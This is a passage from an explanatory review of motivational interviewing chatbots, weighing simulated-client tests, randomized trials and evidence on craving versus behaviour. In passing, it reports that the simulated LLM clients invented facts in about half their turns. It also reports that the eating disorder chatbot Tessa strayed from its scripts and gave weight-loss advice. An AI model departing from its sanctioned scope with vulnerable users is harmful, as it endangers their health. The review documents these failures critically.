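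If self-perception theory is right, it matters why a user produces change talk. If Owen agrees to patches only to finish a paid task, he has no reason to conclude that he wants to quit. Coders could separate change talk that follows advice from other change talk, as Zeng and Nakano did, but that wouldn't detect a user who has worked out what the chatbot is designed to elicit and says it without being advised to.

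### Timing and simulated clients

The table of Owen's conversation leaves out the order of the remarks but has everything needed to calculate all three scores. The chatbot would have scored the same if it had opened with "What would you like to do next?", before Owen had mentioned his cough or his son. Human coders take some account of timing in their overall ratings, but the counts and ratios don't depend on it.

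Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure timing with simulated smokers in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*. They used GPT-5.2, a newer model than the other studies used, to play both counsellor and client. They extracted 83 profiles from MIBot's conversations with real smokers. Each profile lists a person's background, reasons to quit, obstacles, and steps they might take.

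Two kinds of simulated client used these profiles. The ordinary kind had the whole profile from the start and could mention any of it at any time. The stricter kind revealed a reason or an obstacle only when the counsellor asked about that sort of thing, and had to pass through three stages. The counsellor first had to draw out at least one reason to quit and one obstacle, then get change talk to outweigh sustain talk by a set amount, and only then ask for a commitment. If the counsellor repeatedly pressed for plans too early, the client would end the conversation.

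| Counsellor | Ordinary clients who committed to a next step | Stricter clients who did |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberately confrontational chatbot | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot's prompt | 94% | 23% |
| MIBot's prompt with guidance on the client's stage | 100% | 99% |

The ordinary clients are almost useless for testing, since even a chatbot that argued with them got a commitment from 89 per cent. Developers who rely on these clients could easily conclude that a bad counsellor works well.

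With the stricter clients, MIBot's prompt still produced replies that scored well on conventional measures. Its empathy rating averaged 4.45 out of 5, and 96 per cent of its reflections were complex. But fewer than a quarter of the clients committed to anything. The chatbot drew out 90 per cent of the obstacles in their profiles but only 32 per cent of their reasons to quit.

The 99 per cent for the version with guidance is less impressive than it looks, because that chatbot received the same information about the client's stage that the simulation used to decide what the client would do next. With a real client, the chatbot would have to work out the stage itself, as Aimi tries to do.

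Zhu and colleagues also wrote the theory of MI into the stricter clients. These clients are programmed to refuse or argue back when a counsellor confronts them, so the confrontational chatbot was bound to do badly. The test can show whether a chatbot follows the theory, but not whether the theory is true of smokers. The clients also don't stick closely to the people they imitate. In conversations with MIBot, the stricter ones made up facts in 47 per cent of their turns and the ordinary ones in 55 per cent.

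Mahmood (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Chatbot for Moving Smokers*, compared simulated smokers with real ones. He gave each simulated smoker the characteristics of one of MIBot's participants and had it talk to the chatbot. The amount of change talk from the simulated smokers correlated at 0.57 with that from the real ones, which makes the simulations a moderately good guide to how the real smokers talked. The simulated smokers produced 54 per cent less motivational language with a confrontational chatbot than with one that followed MI. They were therefore more sensitive to the quality of the counselling than Zhu and colleagues' ordinary clients, and could help developers catch obvious faults before they test a chatbot on people.

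Most of the other results come from older models: GPT-4o for MIBot and for Zeng and Nakano's chatbots, Llama 3.3 for Aimi, and models available by May 2025 for Jha and colleagues' benchmark. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable, and could probably write shorter and less repetitive replies if developers instructed them to. But a better model would not make a paid participant's agreement more sincere, and it could make a simulated client more convincing without making it resemble a real smoker more closely.

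## What randomized studies of chatbot versions found

A chatbot can score well on fidelity without changing its users. Researchers have seldom tested whether one helps by randomly assigning some people to use it and others to do something else. Karve, Calpey and colleagues (2025), in *New Doc on the Block*, searched for studies published between January 2018 and February 2025 that tested software delivering MI or a part of it, such as reflections. They found 15 studies, nine of which used rule-based programs. Six of the 15 were about smoking. Most were early pilots that tested whether people found the chatbot usable and pleasant, and people generally did. By the reviewers' count, only five studies reported on behaviour, and none followed it for long.

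Even a count of five is too high. Karve and colleagues name only three of them in their review, and one, a study of the chatbot Woebot for people with substance problems, had no control group. Another is a prototype that they list as an exercise and diet programme with 11 participants, but also credit with prompting more requests for help to quit smoking. In the third, according to the review, smokers who talked to an MI chatbot had stronger intentions to quit afterwards than smokers who talked to a neutral one. The original paper reports no such difference, and stronger intentions would not show that the smokers had changed their behaviour.

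Only three of the 15 studies randomly assigned people to groups. Linwei He of Tilburg University worked on all three, which were about smoking and each compared one chatbot with another. Such a trial can show whether MI works better than another style of conversation, but not whether either chatbot works better than none, because both groups might have changed just as much without one.

### A chatbot against no chatbot

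*Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2026, reports a much larger trial of 627 adults aged 45 to 75 at three primary care centres in Hong Kong. All had, or were at risk of, high blood pressure or diabetes. Some used an automated chatbot for 12 weeks on top of their usual care, and the rest had usual care alone. At 12 weeks, the chatbot group did 576 more MET-minutes of physical activity a week and ate 0.27 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day than the other group. The researchers report that the effects lasted until a follow-up at nine months.

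A MET is the energy a person uses while sitting still. Brisk walking uses about four times as much, so ten minutes of it counts as 40 MET-minutes. The difference of 576 MET-minutes equals about 144 minutes of brisk walking a week, or 20 minutes a day, which is nearly all the exercise that health authorities usually recommend. The change in diet is much smaller, at about two extra portions a week.

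Twenty minutes a day is a surprisingly large effect. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of older exercise chatbots in which 19 trials found an average gain of 735 steps a day, or roughly seven minutes of walking. That is about a third of the Hong Kong figure. There are several reasons to suspect that the Hong Kong chatbot's true effect is smaller than twenty minutes, though it may simply be better than the older chatbots.

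The trial was open-label, so participants knew which group they were in. Researchers usually calculate MET-minutes from a questionnaire about the past week, and people tend to overestimate their own exercise. People who have spent 12 weeks answering a chatbot's questions about exercise have more reason to do so than people who haven't. Overestimation is less likely to explain the blood pressure results, because a cuff reading doesn't rely on memory. Among participants with high blood pressure, the upper reading fell by about 5 mmHg more in the chatbot group, which would be a worthwhile benefit if real. But this was an exploratory analysis of one subgroup, and such analyses produce chance findings fairly often.

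The main analysis also left out 167 of the 627 people, or 27 per cent. If these people were like the others except that the chatbot didn't help them, the average benefit across everyone would fall from 576 MET-minutes to about 420. The bias could be worse if people in the chatbot group were more likely to drop out when they disliked the chatbot or were failing to exercise. People who used the chatbot as intended showed larger effects, which the researchers take as a sign that using it more works better. It might equally be that people who are ready to exercise are also readier to use an exercise app. The same problem arose with the Hong Kong smokers who answered their nurses' messages.

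Another reason for doubt is that the published abstract gives no figure for the trial's primary endpoint, the result by which a trial is supposed to be judged. The public registration, as reproduced by MedPath, lists that endpoint as the Contemplation Ladder, a single rating of how close a person is to changing, from 0 (no thought of it) to 10 (already taking action). The abstract leads instead with exercise, diet and "committed action", a questionnaire measure of how far people persist with goals they value. When researchers measure many things and emphasize the ones that improved, some of the improvements will be luck. The trial's researchers had also hoped for a far larger sample, 1,600 according to Syfrah's copy of the registration.

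It is also unclear how much MI the participants received. BiotechHunter's *Health in Mobile for Community-dwelling Individuals With Chronic Diseases*, another copy of the registration, describes short conversations that combine health messages with reflective questions, which users answer by choosing from a list. The developers drew on change talk and on a theory that people are more motivated when they feel autonomous and competent. But users who pick a reason from a list have not put it into their own words, which was also a fault of the scripted chatbot that Aimi was compared with. If the program did get people walking, it may have done so through reminders and health messages, and the comparison with usual care can't separate their effects from those of the questions.

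By contrast, a trial in eating disorders kept nearly all its participants and gave both groups the same information, but its chatbot did not use MI. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, studied 60 people in Australia who were waiting for treatment. Half had a 30-minute session with a rule-based chatbot that drew on cognitive behavioural therapy. It asked about their symptoms and explained the effects of starvation, the cycle that keeps an eating disorder going, and why regular meals help. The other half read information sheets on the same topics.

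Everyone rated the importance of changing and their confidence from 0 to 10, much as on the readiness ruler.

| Average confidence out of 10 | Before | Within 72 hours | 1 month | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 4.9 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Information sheets | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Confidence rose by 1.6 points after the chatbot session, but three quarters of the gain was lost within a month. Importance hardly changed in either group, since it started at 8.8 and had little room to rise. MIBot's smokers gained 1.8 points of confidence by the end of one conversation, in a study with no control group. Sharp and colleagues' chatbot produced nearly the same immediate gain without MI, while confidence in a control group did not change. So a conversation with a chatbot can probably raise confidence, but the rise need not come from MI. MIBot's follow-up at one week was too early to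 show whether the rise lasts.

The chatbot group did better in other ways. On a scale of eating disorder symptoms from 0 to 6, their average fell from 4.0 to 3.5 after a month, while the other group's fell only to 3.9. About half of each group had started treatment by then, so treatment doesn't explain the gap. By three months, 28 of the 30 chatbot users had started treatment, compared with 21 of the 30 who read the sheets. All 11 people who had not started gave money as a reason, and four of the nine in the comparison group also doubted that they could recover. The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, so expectations may account for part of the difference.

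The trial aimed to reduce illness, and encouraging these users to want less food would be dangerous. In 2023 an earlier eating disorder chatbot, Tessa, departed from its prepared answers and gave people weight-loss advice. Sharp and colleagues kept to a rule-based design partly for safety.

Other researchers in Hong Kong have randomly assigned 177 adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines to either a chatbot that used motivational interviewing techniques or messages with links to government websites. The chatbot came with five educational modules, so the trial can test the combination but not the effect of the interviewing alone.

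### MI against another style of chatbot

To learn whether the MI itself has any effect, researchers have to give both groups a chatbot and vary how it talks. He, Basar and colleagues (2022) did this in *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?* with 153 smokers, who were nearly all students and smoked about five cigarettes a day. Each talked to a rule-based chatbot called Roby in two short sessions, five minutes apart. Both versions covered the same topics in the same order. If a student wrote that she smoked within five minutes of waking, the MI version replied, "You feel that cigarettes help you to start your day." The neutral version repeated the fact or said something like "Got it, let's move on."

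The MI version also asked students what would be good about not smoking, and offered a list only if they couldn't think of anything, while the neutral version gave them common reasons for quitting. This comparison is close to a direct test of the idea behind evoking, since self-perception theory predicts that people will be moved more by reasons they hear themselves give than by reasons they read.

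Motivation to quit, measured on the Contemplation Ladder, rose from 6.1 to 6.7 overall, with no detectable difference between the two versions. Students found the versions equally engaging and empathic. This result doesn't refute the theory, because the students had probably known the usual reasons to quit for years and may have thought of their own while reading the list. The study was also too small to detect a slight advantage: He et al. designed it to find an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, whereas the average advantage of human-delivered MI over other specific treatments was only 0.09.

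The two versions may also have been too alike. When students rated how closely Roby's behaviour matched MI, the MI version scored 3.7 out of 5 and the neutral one 3.5. To get a stronger contrast, the researchers tried again with a confrontational Roby in place of the neutral one.

*Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024) reports this second experiment. The confrontational Roby expressed concern about how much people smoked, challenged their excuses with facts they hadn't asked for, told them how to quit and pressed them to set a quit date. If someone claimed to smoke only socially, it explained why that was still harmful. The MI Roby asked permission before giving information, reflected what people said, and reminded those who weren't ready that the choice was theirs. The 229 people in the analysis were again mostly students who smoked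 about five cigarettes a day and took part for course credit.

| Average score | MI | Confrontational |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (out of 5) | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Working relationship (out of 5) | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Intention to quit before the sessions (0 to 10) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Intention to quit after both sessions (0 to 10) | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Confidence in resisting cigarettes, after both sessions (out of 5) | 2.7 | 2.8 |

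This time users clearly noticed the difference, and they preferred MI, but their intention to quit rose with both chatbots. In the preplanned analysis, intention and confidence contributed almost nothing to the difference between the groups. An exploratory analysis found that intention rose more with MI between the first and second sessions. The final gap of 0.35 points is about 0.12 standard deviations, so any advantage of MI over confrontation with this chatbot is about as small as MI's advantage over rival treatments was with human counsellors.

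The preference for MI also needs a small qualification. The analysis excluded people who didn't finish the conversations and questionnaires, so it doesn't reflect how much they liked the chatbot. Slightly more of them had been talking to the MI version (33 of 145, against 25 of 142).

Confrontation by a chatbot may be milder than confrontation by a person. He and colleagues interviewed 16 of the participants, half from each group. Of those who had talked to the confrontational Roby, a few felt coerced, but one called it "really friendly and understanding", and another had dreaded being told to quit and was relieved that, as she saw it, she wasn't. A program with no authority over the user may provoke less reactance. That would make MI's gentleness less valuable in a chatbot than in a clinic, where the counsellor may be a doctor or work for a court. Many interviewees wanted more facts, especially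 unfamiliar ones, as Aimi's users had wanted more advice.

The pattern resembles Miller's 1993 trial with problem drinkers, in which the confrontational style provoked more resistance but did not lead to significantly more drinking overall. That trial measured drinking, whereas He et al. took their last measurements minutes after the second session, so nobody knows whether either chatbot led anyone to smoke less. The students could also guess the purpose of a chatbot about quitting, and some may have raised their ratings to please the researchers.

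### A result in favour of MI

The best evidence that MI adds something comes from a small diet study with a generative chatbot. Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, compared two versions of the language model Llama 3. One had a long prompt that cast it as an MI counsellor and included examples from real counselling, and the other had plain instructions. The 24 participants were thinking of eating better within the next six months but had no plans to do so in the next 30 days, which is a reasonable definition of ambivalence. Each person talked to both chatbots for about ten minutes, in varying order, about two different concerns, such as too much sugar or too few vegetables.

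Before and after each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their diet immediately. The ratings rose with both chatbots but substantially more with the MI one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Neither chatbot changed what people knew about diet or how serious they thought the risks were, which fits the purpose of MI.

One reason MI did so much better here than in the smoking experiments may be that the participants were more suitable. Bak and colleagues selected for ambivalence, while He and colleagues accepted anyone who had smoked in the past week. A language model can also reflect what someone has just typed, whereas Roby had to pick from prepared lines. But the plain model was a weak comparison. Participants complained that it wrote long, technical paragraphs and asked too few follow-up questions, while the neutral Roby kept its turns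 short and asked about the person's smoking. Any chatbot that asked questions and kept its answers short might have beaten the plain model.

The MI prompt also went beyond MI. It told the model to make people think about the harm of carrying on as they were, and the chatbot broke goals into small steps and sometimes used directive language. It also suggested finding someone to hold the user to account. Some participants found the chatbot's prompts uncomfortable but said the discomfort had motivated them. A strict MI trainer might score the chatbot lower for these things, but they may be part of the reason it worked. The researchers also watched each conversation through a shared screen, which probably made it harder for participants to report that they felt no more inclined to eat vegetables.

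An earlier comparison by the Toronto team had a similar result. Li and colleagues report that the version of their smoking chatbot that generated reflections raised readiness and confidence more in the short term than the version without them. Karve and colleagues classify that study of 349 smokers as iterative development rather than a randomized trial, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

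### Empathy and steering

MI's empathy and its steering could have different effects. Li and colleagues tried to isolate empathy with three exercise coaches on WhatsApp, all running on GPT-4o. One was instructed not to be empathic. A standard version kept the model's usual manner. The third had an extra module that looked for openings for empathy, such as "I could have done better", and replied as health professionals do to such remarks. All three began with a session organised around the four tasks of MI. Participants then had a short check-in every two days and switched to a different version each week for six weeks.

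People could barely tell the versions apart. Their average empathy ratings ranged from 4.6 for the version meant to have none to 5.0 for the version with the most. They reported an average of 4,741 steps a day with the least empathic coach, 5,217 with the standard one and 4,885 with the most empathic one. These differences could easily be due to chance. The most empathic coach did better on one measure, as people's intention to follow its advice and their confidence in doing so improved faster. The improvement was equivalent to about half a point on a five-point scale over the six weeks. It only just reached statistical significance, and the study tested many outcomes.

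Li and colleagues could analyse only 13 of the 33 people who started, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. It is more informative about measuring empathy. If users can't say which chatbot was empathic, their ratings of empathy are a poor guide to how the chatbot was built, and a good rating for MIBot or Roby may reflect little more than politeness. Of the 106 people who completed the initial survey, more leaned towards a direct coach than an empathic one.

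Li and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Chauvin and colleagues had older French adults use one of three programs to talk about physical activity. One steered the conversation using the principles of MI, and two were non-directive. Users found the non-directive virtual character more empathic, and it increased their own interest in being active and their confidence in overcoming obstacles. Everyone had a single session, and the last measurement came a week later. If the result holds up, a chatbot might strengthen motivation without leaning towards an answer and so avoid some of the objections to steering, though this would not show that people then exercise more.

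### Typing instead of talking

A chatbot also changes the medium, because most people speak to a counsellor but type to a program. Llanes, Amastae and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language*, tested the effect of the medium alone by using human interviewers in both groups. The participants were 150 students with mixed feelings about using or not using cannabis, 47 of whom had never tried it. Half were interviewed in person, and the other half exchanged instant messages with an interviewer in the next room who followed the same script.

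| Average per interview | Face to face | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Words | 2,011 | 1,016 |
| Separate statements | 98 | 50 |

Typed interviews took three times as long as spoken ones and produced half as many words. Change talk made up a similar share of what students said in both groups, and the difference in the share of sustain talk was borderline. Going by these figures, 20 minutes of typing yields about as many words as three and a half minutes of speech. The gap should be narrower with a chatbot, which saves the time a human interviewer spends typing, but a 20-minute session with MIBot still contains less conversation than 20 minutes of speech. The slowness of typing may also explain why Zeng and Nakano's chatbot users voiced so little change talk.

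Two months later, the researchers reached 112 of the students and found no significant difference in how often the two groups used cannabis. This isn't evidence that either format reduces use, because the trial had no group without an interview and the interviewers weren't trying to reduce use. Some US states were legalising cannabis at the time, so Llanes and colleagues chose to stay neutral and ask equally about its benefits and drawbacks, which is in effect counselling with neutrality.

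The researchers included Amrhein, who had found in 2003 that growing commitment predicted drug use, and they used his coding manual. Strength of commitment did not predict later cannabis use across the whole sample. The relationship differed by format. Stronger commitment was associated with less use after spoken interviews and slightly more after typed ones, but neither trend was significant by itself. The researchers averaged commitment over the whole interview, whereas Amrhein's earlier result depended on how it changed from beginning to end. The findings are still a reason for developers to be cautious about treating typed change talk as a sign that a chatbot is working.

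### Aiming at less and aiming at more

The table sets out these trials by what they wanted people to do. The two studies by He and colleagues appear with their years.

| Study | Aim | Comparison | People analysed | Last measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings* | More exercise, fruit and vegetables | MI chatbot and usual care, or usual care alone | 460 | 9 months | More of both with the chatbot |
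| Li and colleagues | More exercise | Three levels of empathy | 13 | 6 weeks | No significant difference in steps |
| Bak and colleagues | Less sugar, salt or fat, or more fruit and vegetables | MI chatbot or plain chatbot | 24 | Straight after | Intention rose with both, more with MI |
| He and colleagues, 2022 | Less smoking | MI chatbot or neutral chatbot | 153 | Straight after | Motivation rose equally |
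| He and colleagues, 2024 | Less smoking | MI chatbot or confrontational chatbot | 229 | Straight after | Users preferred MI; intention rose with both |
| Sharp and colleagues | Fewer eating disorder symptoms | Chatbot without MI, or information sheets | 60 | 3 months | Fewer symptoms; confidence rose, then mostly fell back |
| Llanes and colleagues | Neither | Typed or spoken interviews with a person | 112 | 2 months | No difference in cannabis use |

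The one trial in which an MI chatbot changed behaviour aimed to get people to do more of something. None of these trials shows an MI chatbot getting people to smoke, drink, eat, play or spend less. We can't conclude from this that chatbots are worse at reducing a behaviour than increasing one, because the smoking trials ended before anyone had time to smoke less. Human counsellors using MI have had modest success with both. But evidence that a chatbot can help people walk more is weak evidence that it can help them smoke less, because a person can add a walk to the day without giving up anything she enjoys.

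A convincing answer for smoking would take a very large trial. Suppose that 11 of every 100 smokers quit after using an MI chatbot and 9 of every 100 after using another kind of chatbot, the same rates as for human counsellors in Lindson and colleagues' review. Researchers would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A trial that size is hardly possible with human counsellors, who would have to hold thousands of interviews. Chatbot interviews cost almost nothing, so most of the money would go towards finding the smokers again six months later and testing whether they had really quit.

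A smaller trial aims to reduce gaming and social media use. Yang, Wang and colleagues published their plan for it in July 2026 as *Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions*. They intend to recruit at least 330 pupils in Hong Kong whose answers to a screening questionnaire suggest an addiction to either. Two groups will get educational material through WhatsApp for five weeks, and one will also get a chatbot that combines MI with advice suited to how ready the pupil is to change. The researchers will measure symptoms again three months after the programme.

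The chatbot will also send videos, games and stories, and a trained assistant will answer questions twice a day, so a good result could have several causes. But Yang and colleagues will ask the pupils how autonomous and competent they feel about cutting down, and test whether changes in those feelings explain any benefit. The answers should at least show whether the pupils feel cutting down is their own choice.

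## Whether the method reduces desire or only changes decisions

A pupil in that trial might cut down on gaming because games appeal to him less, or because he has decided to stop even though they appeal to him as much as ever. People call both "wanting less". For Owen, the smoker who told a chatbot about his morning cough and his wish to play football with his son, the craving (the felt urge for a cigarette) might weaken. He might also change his mind about what is worth having, decide to stop, become more confident that he could, or smoke less. Each of these five changes can happen without the other four.

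| What changes | How it might happen to Owen |
|---|---|
| Craving | He starts a medicine that dulls the urge, but still lights up on every break out of habit. |
| Judgement | He concludes that cigarettes aren't worth being out of breath on the football pitch, but keeps putting off doing anything about it. |
| Decision | A surgeon won't operate on his knee until he quits, so he resolves to stop on Monday. He still thinks smoking is worth it and expects to fail. |
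| Confidence | A workmate who smoked more than he does gives up. Owen thinks he could too, if he ever wanted to. |
| Consumption | His employer bans smoking on site. He smokes four fewer a day and misses every one. |

The readiness ruler measures importance, readiness and confidence. Importance is roughly a judgement, and readiness is close to a decision. Counting cigarettes measures consumption. Neither method measures craving, which needs a separate question that researchers testing chatbots have seldom asked. Karve and colleagues list craving as an outcome for only one of the 15 studies in their review.

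### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 distinction between first-order and second-order desires helps to state what MI is for. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who has conflicting first-order desires to take a drug and to refrain. The addict wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

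People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but does not want to take the drug.

If Owen wants his desire to keep up with his son to win out over his urge to smoke, he resembles the unwilling addict. A counsellor using MI tries to strengthen that desire, which he already has, and to get him talking about how he wants to live. The method doesn't claim to remove the urge. None of the seven kinds of change talk requires the urge to weaken, and Owen could say "I'm going to quit on Monday" while longing for a cigarette. If the counselling worked perfectly, he might never smoke again and still crave cigarettes for years. That would please his doctor, but if Owen had wanted to be free of the craving, he would have got only part of what he wanted. His siding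 with one desire also doesn't settle whether that desire is truly his own, since the conversation may have influenced which side he took.

### Craving and use in the Woebot studies

Woebot is a chatbot app that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *A Therapeutic Relational Agent for Reducing Problematic Substance Use (Woebot)*, adapted it for people with alcohol or drug problems by adding elements of motivational interviewing, mindfulness and dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to tolerate distress. They gave it to 101 adults for eight weeks, with no control group.

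Among the only 51 people who completed the final survey, the share bothered by moderate to extreme cravings fell from 69 to 47 per cent. Their occasions of use in the past month fell from 29.5 to 20.1, counting each day of using one substance as one occasion. People also rated their cravings in the app from 0 to 4, and the average fell from 1.6 in the first week to 0.9 in the ninth. But the number of people giving ratings fell from 82 to 20 between those weeks, and those whose cravings persisted may have been the most likely to stop using the app.

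The same team then randomly assigned 180 adults, most of whom had problems with alcohol, to use Woebot straight away or to wait eight weeks for it (*A randomized controlled trial of a therapeutic relational agent*, 2021).

| Average change over eight weeks | Woebot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions of use in the past month | −9.1 | −3.3 |
| Craving (0 to 4) | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Confidence in resisting urges (0 to 100) | +11.8 | +5.3 |

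Only the difference in use is statistically significant. Much of the fall in craving in the earlier study would probably have happened without Woebot, because craving fell almost as much among people on the waiting list. Woebot users as a group had no detectable advantage in craving, even though the program included a lesson they liked on urge surfing, a mindfulness technique in which people watch a craving rise and pass without acting on it.

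The trial isn't precise enough to show that Woebot changed what people did without changing their desires. By a rough calculation, its data are compatible with craving falling about a third of a point more with Woebot than without it. Relative to how much people's scores varied, that would be as large as the effect on use. Across both groups, people who cut down more also tended to report a larger fall in craving, with a correlation of 0.35. This could be because weaker cravings make it easier to cut down, or because cutting down weakens cravings.

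Unlike the smoking trials, this one found that a chatbot reduced self-reported consumption. But Woebot's 66 lessons and exercises came from several kinds of therapy, so the result can't be credited to MI. A third trial compared Woebot with fact sheets. According to Syfrah's *NCT04925570* (2021), a copy of the trial's registration, the researchers planned to ask separately about people's desire to quit, how likely they thought they were to succeed, and how hard they expected quitting to be. CED Clinic's *A relational agent for treating substance use in adults*, a short summary of the trial, reports that substance use fell more with Woebot than with the fact sheets, but gives no results for desire or craving.

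### Less craving, same relapse

A more recent trial in China found almost the opposite pattern. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0)*, studied 93 people in hospital for alcohol problems. All received medication, exercise and education. Half also had ten sessions with a virtual therapist, an animated figure that spoke from a script combining MI, cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness.

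Craving rose in both groups after they went home. On a scale from 0 to 10, the rise was about 1.8 points smaller in the virtual therapist group after one month and 2.0 points smaller after three. Relapse was also less common in this group at one month (49 per cent against 70 per cent), but by three months it was about equal, at 72 and 74 per cent. The relapse figures count everyone who dropped out as having relapsed.

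Dropout makes the craving result doubtful. By three months, 21 of the 47 people who had used the virtual therapist had dropped out, compared with 8 of the other 46. In the main analysis, the researchers replaced each missing craving score with that person's last available one. For some people that score dated from their hospital stay, when craving was low, so this would make craving look lower in the group with more dropouts. A second method of filling in missing scores gave similar results, but it assumes that people who dropped out had similar cravings to comparable people who stayed.

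Even if the effect on craving is real, motivational interviewing may not have caused it. The two groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about motivation, and the sessions also covered stress, sleep and mindfulness. In both groups, people under more stress had larger increases in craving.

In drug treatment too, less craving does not always mean less use. The American Society of Addiction Medicine (2026) describes a study comparing a combination of naltrexone and bupropion with a placebo. Among people taking the medicines, those with less craving were consistently more likely to start giving drug-free urine samples. In the placebo group, this link had largely disappeared by the fifth and sixth weeks. Impulsive people were less likely to stop using even when their cravings were no stronger than other people's. So even if a chatbot reduced craving, many of its users might keep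 smoking or drinking.

### Craving after counselling by people

Some trials of human counsellors have measured craving after MI without adding other therapies to it. In *Curative effect observation among patients with alcohol dependence in rehabilitation period*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 100 men at a Chinese hospital to weekly group MI or routine health education. All of them took oxazepam, a sedative. Over three months, average craving fell from about 27 to 7.1 with MI and to 8.7 with education, on a scale that goes up to 30.

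The difference of 1.6 points is statistically significant but small compared with the fall of about 18 points in the comparison group. The starting scores are also surprisingly uniform, with a standard deviation of less than 2 points, versus about 7 among heavy drinkers in an American trial that used the same questionnaire. Men who met every week in groups of five also had company and attention, which might ease craving regardless of what the counsellor said.

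*The impact of motivational interviewing on relapse to substance use among women* reports a much larger effect. Sixty women at a drug treatment centre in Iran received either standard care or eight sessions of group MI. Two months later, the MI group's scores for desire to use drugs had improved by 81 per cent compared with standard care, and its scores for the likelihood of using them in risky situations by 82 per cent. These improvements are far larger than MI usually achieves and need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. Because the two scores improved by almost the same amount, the questionnaire may also have failed to separate how much the women wanted drugs from how well they expected to resist them.

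These trials give some reason to think that MI can reduce craving, but they are weak evidence for a large effect. Research on mindfulness and craving has gone further. *Mindfulness interventions for craving reduction in substance use disorders and behavioral addictions* (Demina, Petit and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of randomized trials with craving as its outcome.

### Looking for desire in the brain

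People may not report their cravings accurately, especially to researchers who have been helping them to stop. Brain scans are another way to look for a change in desire. In *How psychosocial alcohol interventions work*, Feldstein Ewing and colleagues (2011) gave ten adults with alcohol dependence a session of MI, then scanned their brains while showing them alcohol cues and their own change talk and sustain talk from the session. Reward areas of the brain responded to the alcohol cues after sustain talk, but the researchers found no significant response after change talk.

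The result fits the idea that hearing your own reasons for change dampens desire, at least for a moment. But reminding people why they like drinking may have strengthened their response, in which case change talk may not have weakened it. With ten people, the scans could also easily have missed a real response after change talk. The study can't show whether any effect lasted until the participants next encountered alcohol in daily life.

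In a later study by the same group, binge drinkers' own statements produced more activity in brain areas linked to introspection than statements the researchers had chosen. This was true of both change talk and sustain talk. People's own words may therefore engage them more without pushing them towards change.

A randomized trial found no sign that MI dampens the brain's response to alcohol. In *Elucidating the Effect of a Brief Drinking Intervention Using Neuroimaging*, Grodin, Ray and colleagues (2019) assigned heavy drinkers who weren't seeking treatment to either one session based on MI or a video about astronomy. Immediately afterwards, they scanned the participants' brains while giving them tiny tastes of alcohol and water. Among the 46 people who completed the study, the two groups did not differ significantly in their brain responses or in their drinking over the next four weeks.

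In *An Examination of Motivation to Change and Neural Alcohol Cue Reactivity* (Grodin, Lim and colleagues, 2019), drinkers rated the importance of changing at 6.3 out of 10 after the session, compared with 4.7 after the video. Readiness was almost identical in the two groups, and confidence did not differ significantly. The session seems to have changed the drinkers' judgement but not their decisions, their drinking or their response to alcohol, though the trial was too small to rule out modest effects on the last three.

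Brain responses don't directly measure desire. In Grodin and colleagues' trial, people with stronger responses to alcohol in the precuneus and prefrontal cortex later had fewer heavy drinking days. Activity in these areas may reflect people thinking about themselves or holding themselves back. Other studies have linked both stronger and weaker responses in the striatum, a region involved in reward and habit, to relapse.

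### More able or less tempted

In the chatbot studies, people's confidence that they could change has tended to rise more than the importance they placed on changing, as it did among MIBot's smokers. This suggests that the smokers felt more able to quit, rather than less tempted to smoke. A 20-minute conversation can plausibly remind a smoker that he once went two weeks without a cigarette, but it seems less likely to undo an urge he has been reinforcing several times a day for years.

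Part of the pattern comes from where people started. MIBot's smokers had rated their confidence much lower than the importance of quitting, so confidence had more room to rise. Grodin and colleagues' drinkers began with confidence of about 6 and importance of about 5, and their importance ratings rose instead. Their counsellors also told them how their drinking compared with other people's and how it might affect their health, both of which bear on why change matters. The pattern may therefore depend on the people and the content of the session rather than on whether a human or a chatbot conducts it.

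Confidence can rise because craving has fallen, since a weaker urge is easier to resist. In the Woebot trial, people whose confidence rose more tended to report larger falls in craving. The correlation was −0.51, stronger than the correlation between confidence and any other outcome the researchers examined. Developers who want to know whether users feel less tempted need to ask them about craving directly.

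### Whether craving fades later

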